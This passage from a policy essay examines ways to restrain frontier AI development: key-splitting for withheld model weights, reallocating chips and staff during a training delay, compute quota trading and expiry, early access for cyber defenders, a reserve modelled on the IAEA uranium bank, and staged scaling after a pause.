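One holder alone has a single point, and a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. With ordinary whole numbers, though, a little information leaks. The second holder knows that 13 is the secret plus twice a whole number, so the secret must be odd. Real systems avoid this leak by using remainders after division by a very large prime number. They also encrypt the weights with a key that is far too long to guess, and split that key among the holders.

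The developer is less likely to get the key secretly if it holds none of the shares. Suppose it holds one of the three, and each of the other two holders has an independent 5% chance of secretly helping it. The developer needs only one of them, so its chance of getting the key is about 10%. If outsiders hold all three shares, each with the same 5% chance of helping, the developer needs two of them, and its chance falls to about 0.7%. But the outsiders could then also refuse to let the developer use its own model, even for safety research.

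Split control is already used elsewhere. The organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names can use its master signing key only when at least three of seven appointed outsiders take part. Anthropic announced in 2025 that two people must authorise access to protected model weights, but both can be its own employees. No developer appears to have given outsiders shares in the key to a withheld frontier model.

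A split key protects only the copy of the model encrypted with it. It doesn't stop a developer from using another copy, or from training a similar model if it still has the data, code and chips. Licensed chips could make retraining harder if the licences covered every chip the developer could reach. Decrypting the model is also hard to undo, because anyone who sees the assembled key can write it down. A sealed chip could assemble the key internally and run the model without revealing either, but that would depend on the same security features that Harack would not trust against a great power.

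### Moving chips and staff

While a restraint lasts, the developer has to decide what to do with the resources it would have used. Unused chip time can't be saved for later. If Anthropic had reserved 50,000 chips for the training run it delayed, a six-week delay would free about 50 million chip-hours.

The company could use those chip hours to serve customers. The income makes restraint cheaper and therefore easier to sustain, but it can pay for a larger training run afterwards. The developer may also be able to train a successor on the better answers its model gives customers. An agreement that moves chips to customer service should specify whether the developer may train on these answers.

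The developer could also give the chip-hours it held back to safety researchers or outside testers. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised the US government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, along with technical staff to work beside government evaluators. This promise is even harder to check than OpenAI's 20% pledge because it contains no number. If it specified chip-hours per quarter, the government's testers could tell whether they had received them.

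A company can reassign staff, and reverse the move, more easily than it can reallocate chips. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic transferred people from various teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees during the pretraining delay. If they return to capabilities research when the delay ends, the company will have slowed that research for a few weeks. If some of the moves are permanent, the effect will last longer. A company that wants credit for reassigning people should also publish how long they will stay in their new roles.

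### Trading and pooling unused quota

If developers agree on yearly compute limits, a developer that doesn't use its full allowance could sell the rest, save it or contribute it to a shared project.

Trading allowances works well for some kinds of pollution because the damage depends mainly on the total, but it suits AI less well. Suppose five companies may each use 10^24 FLOP a year on training. If four sell their allowances to the fifth, the total stays the same, but one company can train a model with five times as much compute as any of them could before. An agreement could also limit the size of any single run, so that a buyer could train more models but not a larger one.

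Unused compute allowances should expire, because a developer that saved its allowance for three years could use it all on one enormous run. From 1995 the United States gave power stations yearly allowances to emit sulphur dioxide and let them keep what they didn't use. By the end of 1999 they had saved more than 11 million tons' worth, over a year's supply for the whole programme, and for several years afterwards they emitted more than the yearly allocation. This was acceptable for acid rain, since early cuts were good for the forests.

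Pooling unused quota for a joint safety project avoids both problems if all contributors can see the work. Harack and colleagues judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, so this is one of the few uses of spare quota that wouldn't have to wait for new technology.

### Early access for defenders

A developer can also give defenders access before general release. Project Glasswing gave its partners nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The June expansion added operators in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

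Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has written a repair and users have installed it. Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. This suggests that the share of flaws repaired would be a better release condition than a number of weeks. The developer could wait until, say, 90% of the critical flaws its partners had reported were repaired, and software maintainers could confirm the figure without seeing the model. The condition would also need a final date, because some maintainers never respond and Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

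The choice of defenders also matters. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced tools, so the 200 partners were at most 0.2% of them. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which already had strong security teams. Including them made sense because so many people use their software. But early access is also worth money, and a company that grants it should publish its criteria so that those it refuses can challenge the decision.

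### The uranium bank

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the material for ordinary reactor fuel, and has published the terms for releasing it. The reserve is in eastern Kazakhstan and received its first delivery in October 2019. It holds up to 90 tonnes, about enough for one full load of a large power reactor. It is meant to reassure countries that they can get fuel even if suppliers cut them off, so that they have less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs.

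The fuel bank's terms specify the condition for a release, the evidence required and who judges it. A country can buy uranium from the bank if an exceptional disruption has cut off its supply and it can't get fuel on the market or from another state. It must have a comprehensive inspection agreement in force, and the agency's latest report must have found no diversion of declared nuclear material. The agency's director general decides whether a request meets the criteria, which the agency's governing board approved in advance. The country pays the market price up front, and the money goes towards refilling the bank. The country may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the agency's consent.

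AI companies or states could set up a similar reserve of computing time or of access to a withheld model. A country facing a wave of cyberattacks could then get help from a model like Mythos on terms set in advance, without persuading Anthropic or the US government during the emergency. That might weaken one argument for the country to build such a model itself. The operator could also end the help by switching off access, whereas nobody can recover uranium fuel that a reactor has burnt.

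The board approved the bank in 2010, nine years before the first uranium arrived, and donors contributed about $150 million. No country appears to have drawn on it yet, so nobody knows whether the director general would apply the criteria evenly to a state that powerful members disliked. An AI reserve would also need regular replacement, because a withheld model may be out of date in a year, while uranium stays useful for decades.

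### Progress stored up during a pause

A common objection to pausing is that it only stores up progress, which then arrives all at once. Chipmakers keep producing chips and researchers keep finding better methods, so the first training run after the pause can be much larger and more efficient than the last one before it. People then have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady.

The first training run after a one-year pause could have the equivalent of 12 times as much compute as the last run before it, if compute and methods kept improving at their recent rates. The compute used for frontier training has been growing about fourfold a year, and one estimate is that better methods add a further factor of 3. If the pause also stopped chip purchases, only the gain from better methods would remain. Slower research would also reduce the gain.

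AI systems may make this worse. Pachocki thinks they could produce an avalanche of better pretraining methods as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will advance fast enough to let developers use them all. If AI systems could keep looking for such methods during a pause, developers would accumulate untried ideas.

Developers don't have to release everything at once. An agreement could spread a 12-fold increase over a year by raising the ceiling by a factor of about 1.9 every three months, and require new tests before each step. Pachocki's proposal similarly calls for a series of limits, each with its own requirement. Access can also widen in stages, first by user and then by type of request, as it did with Mythos.

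Supporters of staging should admit that it would leave developers a year behind where they would have been, because multiplying effective compute by 1.9 every three months only matches the pace before the pause. To catch up within a year, developers would have to multiply it by about 3.5 every three months, which would bring back much of the sudden change that staging was meant to prevent. A developer outside the agreement could use that year to take the lead.

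The objection is therefore a weak reason never to pause, though it does show why a pause shouldn't just be left to expire. A year's delay may be worthwhile if people use it to repair software, improve monitoring and build better tests. But inspectors would have to stay on after training resumed, because companies with full data centres and a year's worth of untried ideas would have more to gain from skipping a stage than they had from breaking the pause.
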